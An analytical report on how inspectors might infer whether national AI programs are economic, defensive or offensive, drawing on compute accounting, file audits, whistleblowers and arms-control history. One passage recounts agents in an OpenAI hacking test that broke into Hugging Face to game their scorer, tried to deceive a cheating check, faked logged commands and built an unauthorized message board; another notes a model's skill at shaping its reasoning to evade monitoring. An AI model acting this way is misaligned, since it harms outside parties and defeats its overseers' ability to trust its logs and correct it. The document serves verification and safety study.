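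Heavy traffic that fits the declared service is evidence of a commercial use. Suppose 80 percent of economic programs have such traffic, compared with 20 percent of defensive programs and 20 percent of offensive ones. With the earlier prior of 70 percent economic, 10 percent defensive and 20 percent offensive, the probability of an economic purpose rises to 90 percent. The probability of an offensive purpose falls to 6 percent and that of a defensive purpose to 3 percent, but an offensive purpose is still twice as likely as a defensive one.

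That calculation treats the purposes as mutually exclusive, which makes the traffic look more reassuring than it is. Customers account for 30 percent of the chip-hours in the ledger, and confirming that row reveals little about the other 70 percent, which could serve another purpose. The traffic also wouldn't show that someone had transferred a trained model out. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it could cross a 15-gigabit connection in under a minute. It would add about one part in 160,000 to the traffic for the 100 days.

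Light traffic is also ambiguous. It suggests that the site isn't serving the public, but a company may do its research in one building and serve its customers from another.

An inspector who read the traffic would learn more than one who only measured its volume. nacicankaya describes boundary traffic as capturing the "intent" of the work, because it includes users' prompts, training scripts and instructions to the scheduler. This is the intent of a particular job, such as training a certain model on certain data, and may differ from the intent of the program's directors. The proposal also wouldn't send the inspector the messages themselves, which the operator would keep. The taps would record the traffic's headers and a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that lets the inspector check later whether the operator has produced the original.

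Developers can classify their customers' activities, but they also do this by analyzing content. Anthropic (2026) uses a privacy-preserving analysis of conversations to study how people use Claude, and one of its classifications divides use into personal, educational and work purposes. The work category would presumably include both a cyber command's requests and an accountant's.

### Which entries shift the odds

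The table below compares what an inspector might find behind each row under the three purposes. It describes plausible programs, not known cases.

| Activity | Economic | Defensive | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Heavy traffic to many users, with sales to match | Light use by ministries and grid operators | Light use by a military command, or none |
| Final training runs | A general model, trained for weeks on thousands of chips | A similar general model, or a small run to adapt an existing one | A similar general model, or a small run to adapt an existing one |
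| Experiments | Many short runs to find better training methods | Many short runs, some using data on software flaws | Many short runs, some using data on software flaws |
| Research agents | Agents that write code and start trial runs day and night | The same work, perhaps on an isolated network | The same work, perhaps on an isolated network |
| Evaluations | Tests of customer tasks, with hacking tests as a safety check | Tests of finding and repairing flaws | Tests of finding and exploiting flaws |
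| Safety work | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Making the model reliable and hard to tamper with | Making the model reliable, with little training to refuse |

The rows that use most of the research compute are the least informative. A better training method or a more capable research agent helps anyone who wants a better model, so the rows for final training runs, experiments and agents look much the same in all three columns. If the inspector can verify only one row, it should be customer service, because outside records can confirm it and it separates economic programs from the others fairly well.

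Evaluations could help reveal a program's purpose if the ledger listed the tests. Hacking tests alone would reveal little, because commercial developers run them too. Chan and colleagues mention that one of Anthropic's models had already reached the top of all the company's cyber evaluations. The share of compute used for these tests would reveal more. An operator that used 15 percent of its compute on hacking tests would be hard to mistake for an ordinary software company. It might still be a ministry trying to find flaws before anyone else did, unless the tests rewarded working attacks and never required a repair.

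The safety row is a weaker hint of a program's purpose. A company that sells to the public has more reason than a cyber command to train its models to refuse dangerous requests. But an economic program might have little refusal training because it sells only to trusted businesses, or because it is careless. The size of the row is also a poor guide. Raj reports that Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much compute. OpenAI's safety and alignment effort, measured in weeks of staff time, grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026. Much of that growth followed a July incident in which its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. A sudden change in this row may therefore reflect a recent incident rather than a change in the program's purpose.

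Some labels would be very strong evidence of a program's purpose if they ever appeared. An operator has little reason to write "development of attacks on foreign power grids" next to a job unless it is true. Mikhailov's boast about the Russian computers was credible for a similar reason, since it hurt his own case. The label "defensive research" lacks that credibility because an offensive program would use it too, so the inspector would have to read the jobs themselves.

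## Reading the models, data, code and research logs

An inspector who is allowed to read the jobs can examine a program's content rather than only measure its compute. The files include the trained models, the data and code that produced them, and the logs of what researchers and agents did. Baker and colleagues use "data" broadly, to cover training data, the prompts given to a finished model, and the model's outputs. By "code" they mainly mean the training algorithms, including the model's architecture and optimizer settings.

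These files record the research content itself, which comes before the workload in the chain from purpose to measurement, so they can carry more information about purpose than a power meter reading can. Some could be nearly decisive. Suppose the prompts for a program's agents include a list of control systems in a rival's power grid, and an inspector would find such a list in 30 percent of offensive programs, 1 percent of defensive ones and 0.1 percent of economic ones (these rates are invented). With the earlier prior of 20 percent offensive, 10 percent defensive and 70 percent economic, finding the list raises the probability of an offensive purpose to 97 percent. It also raises the odds of offense against defense from 2 to 1 to 60 to 1, a much larger shift than any measurement of compute produced. If the inspector finds no list, the probability of an offensive purpose falls only to 15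 percent, because most offensive programs wouldn't leave one where an inspector could read it.

Reward functions, the programs that score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning, are promising too, because they must define success precisely enough for a computer to apply. Developers who reward a model only for breaking into machines want it to break into machines, and those who reward it only when a flaw is gone and the software still works want it to make repairs. Reward functions are also harder to fake than mission statements, because training on a false one would produce the wrong model.

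Training data is usually a weaker sign of purpose, because people can put the same knowledge to different uses. Agents' transcripts record what the agents did and often their reasoning, which can explain an action that looks suspicious from outside.

### Checking that the files are genuine

Iraq showed its inspectors delivery documents it had "recreated", and an AI developer could likewise show inspectors a clean dataset it never used. Baker and colleagues point out that this problem is much the same whatever the rule. The inspector has to establish which models, data and code the operator actually used before testing them.

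An inspector can check whether the declared data and code produced a model by repeating part of the training. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during a run. The inspector picks an interval, trains the earlier copy on the declared data with the declared code, and compares the result with the later copy. If the operator used other data in that interval, the two should differ. To protect the operator's secrets, the test can take place on a small cluster that both sides guard.

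Suppose the reference cluster's final training runs, which used 24 million chip-hours, were a single run with 1,000 intervals. Repeating one interval would take 24,000 chip-hours, or a day on 1,000 chips. That is feasible, but if the operator used forbidden data in only one interval, a single test would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of test as an unsolved problem. They think their methods could verify a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it. The remaining 10 percent matters a great deal to an inspector interested in purpose, since a fine-tuning dataset would fit into it many times over.

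Testing the finished model can expose skills that the declared data doesn't explain. But a dishonest operator may recognize the test and have the model behave differently. Testing also leaves the model's history unclear. If the model helps with an attack, someone may have removed its safeguards by fine-tuning, or the safeguards may never have worked well.

### Rules written as limits on data

Baker and colleagues suggest that negotiators write limits on military models as limits on data, such as data about weapons. This has a clear advantage, because an inspector can find out whether a training set contains missile test records without knowing what anyone meant to do with them.

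The United States briefly had a reporting rule whose compute threshold depended on the type of training data. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the general threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP mentioned earlier and a threshold a thousand times lower, $10^{23}$ FLOP, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. At 40 percent utilization, the reference cluster would reach the general threshold in 29 days and the biological one in 42 minutes.

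An inspector couldn't have enforced the lower threshold by compute accounting alone. A 1 percent error in the cluster's total is 35 times as large as $10^{23}$ FLOP, and power measurements don't show whether the cluster is processing DNA or English. Someone has to look at the data to know which threshold applies, much as exporters of computers to Russia had to know who the customer was before they knew which limit on computer speed applied.

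The word "primarily" also left a gap. Suppose a developer trains a general model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and 2 percent of its data is biological. The developer has used about $10^{24}$ FLOP on biology, ten times the special threshold, but the model is below the general threshold and its data is not primarily biological.

The order's reporting requirement applied regardless of purpose. A vaccine developer and a weapons laboratory would both have had to report a large biological model, because the type of data was a sign of what the model might be able to do. A ban on weapons data would not separate programs by purpose either, since a missile defense program needs data about missiles and a safeguard against hacking needs examples of hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes how the company trained its cyber safeguards on a dataset of harmful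 exchanges, then added attacks generated by its automated testers. An inspector who found that dataset without its documentation might mistake it for an attacker's training material.

Finding the forbidden data can also take a lot of work. Suppose a training set has 10 billion documents, of which a million are about weapons. A classifier that catches all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest would still flag about 10 million other documents, so only 9 percent of the documents it flags would be about weapons. Someone would have to read a sample and decide questions such as whether a history of artillery counts as weapons data.

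The biggest weakness of data limits, as Baker and colleagues concede, is that small models may often be enough for narrow military applications. The fine-tuning run described earlier used 0.6 percent of even the biological threshold, so a limit on the data of large models would not cover it. Lowering the threshold enough to cover it would bring in a huge number of ordinary computers, possibly including consumer hardware, and the inspector would need much more precise methods to check them.

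### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

A case from chemistry shows how much an inspector can learn by reading code. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small American company that used a model to propose molecules for new medicines. A scoring program normally penalized molecules for predicted toxicity, and the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours on the company's own server, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These were only predictions, and the company didn't make any of the molecules.

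The power meter would not have helped here. Proposing and scoring a molecule takes about the same calculation whether the program penalizes or rewards toxicity, so a workload classifier would have no basis for labeling the two differently. The run also used very little compute. Even if the server had held eight modern AI chips, six hours would come to 48 chip-hours, or one part in five million of the reference cluster's total. But an inspector who read the scoring program and knew what it was for could have noticed the change. Very few companies looking for medicines would reward toxicity, so finding that reward would give a very high likelihood ratio in favor of a weapons program over an ordinary drug company.

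The inspector would have been wrong, though, to conclude that the researchers were developing a weapon. They had made the change to prepare a talk for a Swiss government conference on how new technology could affect the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and they wanted to warn people. The inspector could have learned from the code what the job was meant to do, but would have needed the conference invitation or the researchers' testimony to learn why they ran it.

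The case also shows that an inspection's findings can quickly go out of date. The reversal needed no new chips and no large training run, so an approval given in the morning could have been wrong by the evening.

### Searching for software flaws

An inspector can tell rewarding toxicity from penalizing it, but may not be able to tell defensive vulnerability research from offensive. Vulnerability research is the search for flaws that could let an attacker into a piece of software. In either case, an agent reads some code, suspects a flaw, confirms that it is real and writes a description. The logs can be identical until a defender uses the description to write a patch or an attacker uses it to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

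Some searches for software flaws are more likely to be defensive than others. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but its safeguards block searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which users receive much commercial software. Anthropic explains that searches in source code tend to be defensive, while searches in binaries more often come from attackers who don't have the source code. It concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary.

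An inspector could use this distinction. If 80 percent of offensive programs and 20 percent of defensive ones spent much of their time on binaries, finding such work would raise the odds that a program is offensive from 2:1 to 8:1. These rates are invented, and the inspector would have to check the circumstances, because a ministry defending a power grid that runs on purchased software might have only the binaries to search.

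Building exploits seems to be a better sign of a program's purpose than finding flaws, because it is a further step and takes a different skill. In one of Anthropic's tests, three of its models succeeded at finding flaws in 79 to 80 percent of trials, but Mythos 5.1 achieved the highest grade of exploit 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. An operator that trains a model specifically to build exploits is therefore doing something that finding flaws doesn't require.

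But commercial developers also have exploits in their logs. In a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. The target was a simplified setup built around an old version of Firefox, whose flaws Mozilla had since repaired. An inspector who searched the company's logs for exploits would have found hundreds, all from a safety test. Defenders may also build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to repair first.

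The most informative evidence is what the operator does with a flaw after finding it. An inspector could take 100 flaws from last year's logs and ask the makers of the software how many the operator had reported. If a defensive program reported 95 and an offensive one reported 60, the count would distinguish them well. But an operator with both purposes could report 95 and keep the five most useful for an attack. An operator could also have honest reasons for keeping a few, such as a patch that wasn't ready. And if the agency in charge had not yet decided whether to report a flaw or use it, the log could not show which it would do.

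### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, provide an unusually clean test of what can be inferred from training compute. They have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them.

Fable is the public version. Anthropic screens all of its traffic with a probe, a small detector that checks the model's internal activity for signs of cyber work. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a separate model, which helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, then answers instead. These safeguards intervened so consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests that the company considers Fable no more useful for such tasks than Opus 4.8.

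Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic opened it to approved users in the life sciences and planned to add cybersecurity users soon afterward. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that the company initially offered it only to certain US organizations. The same model runs Claude Security, which scans business customers' code for flaws and suggests patches.

An inspector who audited the training would find one model, with one compute total and one set of parameters, so reading the parameters wouldn't help either. The differences are in the filters and the list of approved users, both of which the company could change without retraining the model. If a foreign cyber command got onto the list, the same model could serve an offensive purpose.

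This also complicates tests of capability. An inspector who tested Fable would conclude that the model was no better at hacking than an older one, while an inspector who tested Mythos without safeguards would find it the strongest cyber model Anthropic had released up to then. Both results would be correct for the version tested. Inspectors therefore need to test the unrestricted model to judge what it can do, and read the access policy to judge who can use those capabilities.

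### Inferring motives from agents' messages

Agents' logs can contain a written record of reasoning, which weapons inspectors rarely get. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. If an agent does something alarming, an inspector can read what it wrote beforehand.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a detailed example. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

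The agents' messages and reasoning pointed to a motive for the break-in, which from outside could easily have passed for an offensive operation. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. They believed it would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they tried to deceive that check, though OpenAI had none in place. An inspector could hardly have guessed this from network traffic.

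An agent's motive is different from its operator's purpose. OpenAI ran the test to measure hacking ability, and instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw. The agents carried out the attack to get a passing score, though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. An inspector who treated the attack as evidence of OpenAI's purpose would have wrongly concluded that the company was attacking Hugging Face. An inspector could also miss an offensive purpose, because a cyber command could divide an offensive project into tasks that look harmless, and every agent's transcript would then show an innocent motive.

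Even an explicit order in a log may not come from a person. The agents gave one another assignments, and METR estimates that a single coordinating agent sent about 10 percent of these assignments while it was active. An inspector who found an instruction to attack a company would have to trace it to its source before attributing it to the operator.

The investigators checked their records with a similar kind of tracing. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the message board. An inspector could use this method to check whether an operator had left out any transcripts, provided the messages came from a separate source.

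The investigation also had several weaknesses that would matter more in a hostile inspection. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents faked actions, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they acknowledge they could have missed subtler ones. The agents made little effort to fake their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scoring program to look at it. That may change if models learn that inspectors read it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

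There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that took some time to discover, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that a deceptive action was malicious. An inspector who relied on such summaries might judge a program's motives to be more innocent than they were.

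OpenAI cooperated, but it chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, it added a much broader set, which substantially improved their understanding. An inspector from a rival state might never get a broader set like this.

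### What the operator gives up

This kind of access is risky for the operator, largely regardless of whether it has broken the rules. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI the tradeoff between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later war. The tradeoff is worst when permitted and prohibited work share a facility, and Daley notes that a single cluster could serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

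In vulnerability research, a ministry can best prove that it is protecting its own power grid by sharing a log of all the flaws its agents have found, but that log includes the unrepaired flaws it most wants to hide from a rival. Disclosure would also hurt an offensive program, because a rival that reads its exploits can repair the flaws they depend on.

States have faced this problem before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The inspections were needed for underground tests, which instruments couldn't always distinguish from earthquakes, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

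Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. An agreement should use technical means as well as promises to separate the fact the inspector needs from everything else the inspector might learn. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable for frontier AI against a determined state.

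It seems much easier to filter what inspectors see when they are checking a rule on compute than when they are judging a program's purpose. "Did any training run exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP?" has a yes-or-no answer, so the two sides can design a system that reveals only that answer. They can't set a similar limit for "What is this research for?", because any prompt, dataset or note could turn out to matter. In Iraq, part of the evidence was that the Ministry of Health kept buying small amounts of growth medium when tons of it were supposedly available. A filter designed in advance would probably have removed those routine purchases as irrelevant.

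Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because it can make the operator more cautious. Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears what its rival could infer provides less data. The rival is then less certain and demands more access, which increases the fear. The state also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from data the inspector has stored. Logs that look safe to share today might reveal a laboratory's methods in five years.

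Confidential computing is a partial answer. As Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a chip runs a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip encrypts the program's memory, records a hash, or fingerprint, of the software it has loaded, and signs this record with a secret key from the manufacturer. An inspector who has already reviewed the software can then check the signature and hash to confirm which program ran, without seeing the data it handled.

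This method suits a rule on data quite well. The operator and the inspector could write a program that searches a training set for specified weapons data and outputs only "found" or "not found". The operator would run it in the protected area, and the inspector would see the answer but not the training set. The operator would still have to prove that it trained the model on that set.

Gloria Z gives several reasons for caution. The operator has the chips in its own building, and a state could probably extract their keys by tampering with the hardware. Anyone who controls the manufacturer's keys could sign false records, so a state would have to trust companies that may be based in a rival's territory. The signed record covers only one protected area of a machine, which could run something else outside that area. An operator that hid 1 percent of the capacity of 10,000 chips this way could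 do about $10^{24}$ FLOP of undeclared work in 100 days. The inspector would therefore still need compute accounting to look for the missing capacity.

A more ambitious version would put an AI model in the protected area, let it read every log, and have it report only whether the program was economic, defensive or offensive. This would avoid most of the disclosure, and it may be the best hope for determining a program's purpose by inspection. But both sides would have to trust the model's judgment, and METR's experience suggests that current models are too unreliable for this. If the verdict was "offensive", the operator would deny it, and the inspector couldn't point to the evidence without breaking the confidentiality that had made the inspection possible. The model would also be limited to what the files contain.

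### Research that serves every purpose

Suppose the operator gives in, and the inspector can read every file and knows they are all genuine. Half of the chip-hours in the reference cluster's ledger went to experiments and research agents. Many of the logs would describe work like this: an agent tested whether a change to the optimizer would let a model learn the same amount from a tenth less data, using three small runs on public text, and found that it did in two of them.

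A company, a ministry and a cyber command would all want this result. They could use the same code and data and write the same notes. The files would then be equally likely under each purpose, so reading them would reveal no more about the purpose than measuring power use would. Automating the research doesn't help, since an agent can improve a training method without knowing who will use the model.

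The inspector may still find a revealing job elsewhere in the files, such as a fine-tuning run on exploits. But that job could use a tiny fraction of the total compute, and an operator who expected an inspection would have good reason to run it at another site. The general research is too large to move, so it would stay in the data center, and it would look innocent because most of its content is innocent.

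In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic about verifying at least one kind of general research. They argue that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Verification has tended to succeed under those conditions. They also think a state probably could not keep such a project secret, because a rival could monitor its energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers.

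They may be right that a project of that size would be hard to hide, but it is less certain that it would be separate from the economy. In September 2026, the model that Anthropic called its most capable was on sale to the public, and vetted specialists used a model with the same parameters. Nobody claims that this model is a superintelligence, but its release suggests that the most advanced research can stay closely tied to commercial products. This might not hold for a secret government project.

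Even if inspectors could recognize a superintelligence project, they wouldn't necessarily know its purpose. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive and would race to build superintelligence because they fear a rival will get it first. Such a project would be defensive, but the rival would reasonably see it as a threat to its existence. A state could run the same experiments whether it wanted superintelligence to deter an attack or to launch one, so inspectors could read all of them without learning which it intended.

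## Looking at staff, orders and deployment

Two programs with identical files can differ in who ordered the work and who uses it. To see that difference, an inspector has to look outside the data center, at contracts, budgets, delivery records and the people who wrote them.

Suppose an optimizer change lets a model learn from 10% less data. An inspector could trace the change back to whoever requested and paid for the research, and forward to a product that customers buy, a tool that writes patches for the power grid, or a model that a military unit runs on its own network.

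Knowing that a defense budget paid for the work, or that the military owns the chips, does little to show whether the work is offensive or defensive. A contract is more informative if it lists the deliverables. If it required working exploits against a foreign power grid by a fixed date, the company could hardly explain it as product development. Baker and colleagues include financial audits among their supplementary checks. They also suggest asking whether an activity makes sense for the organization that claims it. For example, a major AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would look suspicious.

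Delivery records could be much stronger evidence. In an invented example, the inspector finds that a program sends the software flaws it discovers to an attack unit and never to the software's makers. If an inspector would find this in 40 percent of offensive programs, 2 percent of defensive ones and 1 percent of economic ones, the probability of an offensive purpose rises from the earlier prior of 20 percent to 90 percent. The odds of offense against defense rise from 2:1 to 40:1. Finding no such deliveries would lower the probability of an offensive purpose only from 20 to 13 percent, and a young research program may not have delivered anything yet. General results are also easy to copy, so the same optimizer change could go to both customers and the attack unit.

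### Who would know the purpose

Baker and colleagues propose three ways of using a program's staff to verify an agreement: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. All three rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. The companies counted differently, and probably left out people such as data center maintenance staff.

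If $n$ people know a secret, and each independently has a probability $q$ of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1 percent and all 287 GPT-4 contributors know the secret, the chance that at least one reveals it is 94 percent. But for a secret about purpose, $n$ is the number of people who know what the results are for, which can be far smaller than the number who do the work. Chip suppliers, builders and finance staff could all notice an undeclared data center, but an engineer who makes training faster doesn't need to know who will use the model. If only ten officials and managers know, the chance drops to about 10 percent, and the directors probably chose those ten for their loyalty.

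A whistleblower program is meant to raise $q$. In one version, the operator regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the inspector controls. Every visit lasts the same amount of time, so the operator can't tell who had something to report. Employees could also use a computer guarded by both sides, with the screen facing away from the guards, to check the operator's declarations about their work. Rewards or asylum might encourage employees to report. The American securities regulator reported about $600 million in whistleblower awards for 2023.

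A manager who came forward could show that an attack unit gave the orders for a project labeled "defensive". But Baker and colleagues doubt that these incentives would overcome a determined effort to divide up the work and select loyal staff. Rewards might also attract false accusations, so they suggest paying only when someone can confirm the claim independently. An inspector can confirm a hidden cluster by visiting it, but it is much harder to confirm what a minister said in a meeting. The operator would also have to agree in advance on what employees may disclose, and might let them say whether a training run happened as declared but not who asked for it.

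Staff may unintentionally reveal something in interviews. The inspector could ask several people separately who reads their reports and what happened to the last flaw they found. Contradictory answers would suggest a cover story, although people also forget things. The operator might send impostors, but the inspector can check interviewees' publications and whether they know what their jobs require. A more basic problem is that an employee who sincerely believes a false explanation will repeat it honestly, so even a perfect lie detector would not help. Baker and colleagues also advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

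National intelligence doesn't need the operator's cooperation. A spy or an intercepted message could get the purpose from the ten people who know it, and this may be the most direct evidence of purpose available to an outside government, but the government may be unable to share it without exposing the source. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect intelligence to reveal the broad outline of a state's AI activity, such as its investment in compute and power, but don't think it can reliably provide detailed knowledge of the state's computations.

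Intelligence can also be wrong. Sigal (2002) recounts in *Verifying a missile accord with North Korea* that American agencies mistakenly concluded that an underground site at Kumchang-ni was part of North Korea's nuclear program. North Korea let American inspectors visit the site twice to see that nothing was wrong. Those visits could settle the question because it was about what the site contained, whereas a visit to a data center would not establish what its directors intended.

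### How automation reduces the number of witnesses

If AI agents took over most of the research and the staff fell from 287 to 20, the chance of a disclosure would fall from 94 to 18 percent, even if all 20 people knew the purpose and each still had a 1 percent chance of disclosing it. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including leaders, data center workers and those who oversee the AI. But a data center worker can report an extra row of servers without knowing what the agents on them are for. Leaders are the most certain to know the purpose, but they also have the most reason to hide it.

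The director of a conventional program has to give hundreds of specialists some explanation of their work, true or false, and some of them may start to doubt it. AI agents can work from a task description alone. Using them in place of specialists removes the people an inspector would interview or a foreign intelligence service might recruit.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train their agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An operator could have this behavior removed, but the person who removed it could become a whistleblower. The idea seems promising for violations that an agent can recognize from its task, but not for general research such as the optimizer change.

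Evidence from outside the organization may also arrive late. Other states can eventually observe the effects of a new product or weapon, but Baker and colleagues note that these effects could take longer to appear if the operator uses its AI internally, for example to do AI research.

### Defectors from the Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any provision for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program despite having joined. Alibek (1998) told the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* that the program involved over 60,000 people by the late 1980s. More than half belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency where Alibek had been second in command.

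If each of those 60,000 people had had even one chance in 1,000 of telling the West, about 60 would have done so. But Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the later inspection visits, describes a very different outcome in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). An accidental release of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk alerted Britain and the United States in 1979, and by the mid-1980s they had a great deal of worrying intelligence. Yet they had nothing credible enough to get the attention of senior policymakers until late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Evidently, having a large staff does little to expose a secret program when the state can keep its employees from talking.

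George Bush and Margaret Thatcher then confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with the information. The Soviet government's written reply to a formal protest in May 1990 was false, and some of its officials knew it. CISSM (2013), a security studies center at the University of Maryland, quotes a deputy foreign minister as telling Alibek, when he delivered the text, that "none of what is written here is true." An inspector with only the official papers would have had a false account.

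In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes. Long negotiations beforehand had given the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts presented chambers for testing airborne germs as agricultural equipment, and milling machines as salt grinders. At Obolensk, the Soviets used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of some laboratories. Alibek took part in these visits on the Soviet side, and after defecting in 1992 he confirmed the deception.

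The three governments agreed on broader access in September 1992. The terms, set out in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), allowed visits to any non-military biological site, with sampling, recordings and staff interviews. Working groups were to negotiate access to military sites and look for equipment or excess capacity "inconsistent with their stated purpose", which is another form of the declared-need test. Only the non-military visits took place.

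The visits of 1993 and 1994 revealed hardened buildings for large-scale production and space for weapon-filling lines. Kelly regards this as confirmation that the Soviets had broken the treaty, but says it fell short of a "smoking gun". The names of the sites were still sensitive in April 1999, when a British minister declined to give them to Parliament, citing commercial confidentiality.

Physical evidence also led people to suspect weapons programs that did not exist, or gave them an excuse to allege them. A Soviet team that toured American sites in December 1991 found derelict bunkers and filling lines from a program that President Nixon had ended in 1969. The team concluded that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve. Kelly considers this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. In 1994 Russian inspectors visited Evans Medical in Liverpool because they suspected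 it of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, and it cleared itself by giving the inspectors the access they wanted.

Defectors' knowledge also goes out of date. Alibek told RFE/RL (1998), an American-funded broadcaster, that Russia was continuing offensive work under the guise of defensive research, which Russian officials denied. He had left the program six years earlier and was relying largely on published papers. In some of them, scientists reported inserting genes from other viruses into vaccinia, a relative of smallpox, and described the work as vaccine research. Alibek found this suspicious because he had helped devise that cover story in the 1980s. But he told Congress that each paper could be justified in some way, and that he couldn't be completely certain of the Russian government's intent. While running the program he had known its purpose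 from his place in the chain of command, but by 1998 he was inferring it from the content of the research, much as an inspector reading an AI program's files would have to.

### The inquiry into Iran's nuclear program

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their declared nuclear material in peaceful use, and looks for signs of undeclared material and activities. From 2002 it became increasingly concerned that organizations linked to Iran's military were doing secret nuclear work, including work on a warhead. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) shows that little of what the agency concluded about this suspected work came from measuring material.

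In 2011 inspectors found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium in a research laboratory's records. Three years later the agency reassessed the amount and judged it to be within normal accounting and measurement uncertainties. It also judged that any nuclear material available to the suspected weapons project would have been within those uncertainties. Nuclear accounting is far more mature than compute accounting, and nuclear material is much rarer than FLOP, yet the quantity involved could have been too small to detect. A fine-tuning run could similarly fall within a 1 percent error in compute accounting.

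The agency learned more from information about people and organizations. This information came from the agency's own work, other states and Iran itself. The agency found it credible overall because it was consistent in its technical content, the people and organizations involved, and the dates. According to this information, the activities began in the late 1980s and later came under the AMAD Plan, a project led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that stopped in late 2003. Iran denied that the plan had existed but confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organizations.

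Procurement records were harder to interpret. Iran had bought equipment through companies with no direct link to its atomic energy organization or defense ministry, which disguised the final user. But these purchases were mainly for producing nuclear fuel, and sanctions gave Iran a reason to disguise even fuel-related purchases. The agency also asked about an inquiry into buying a high-speed camera, which can be useful in weapons work. Iran replied that the camera was meant for a conventional purpose and that it had never bought one.

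In 2015 Iran submitted written explanations, and the IAEA sent back questions about ambiguities in them. Experts from both sides met on seven days that September and October, and inspectors visited several locations. In December the agency concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" before the end of 2003. It added that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills, and that it had no credible indications of such activities after 2009.

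The agency took 13 years to reach a judgment about a coordinated effort that had ended 12 years earlier. It also found no credible information that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and RFE/RL reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister took the assessment as confirmation that the program was peaceful.

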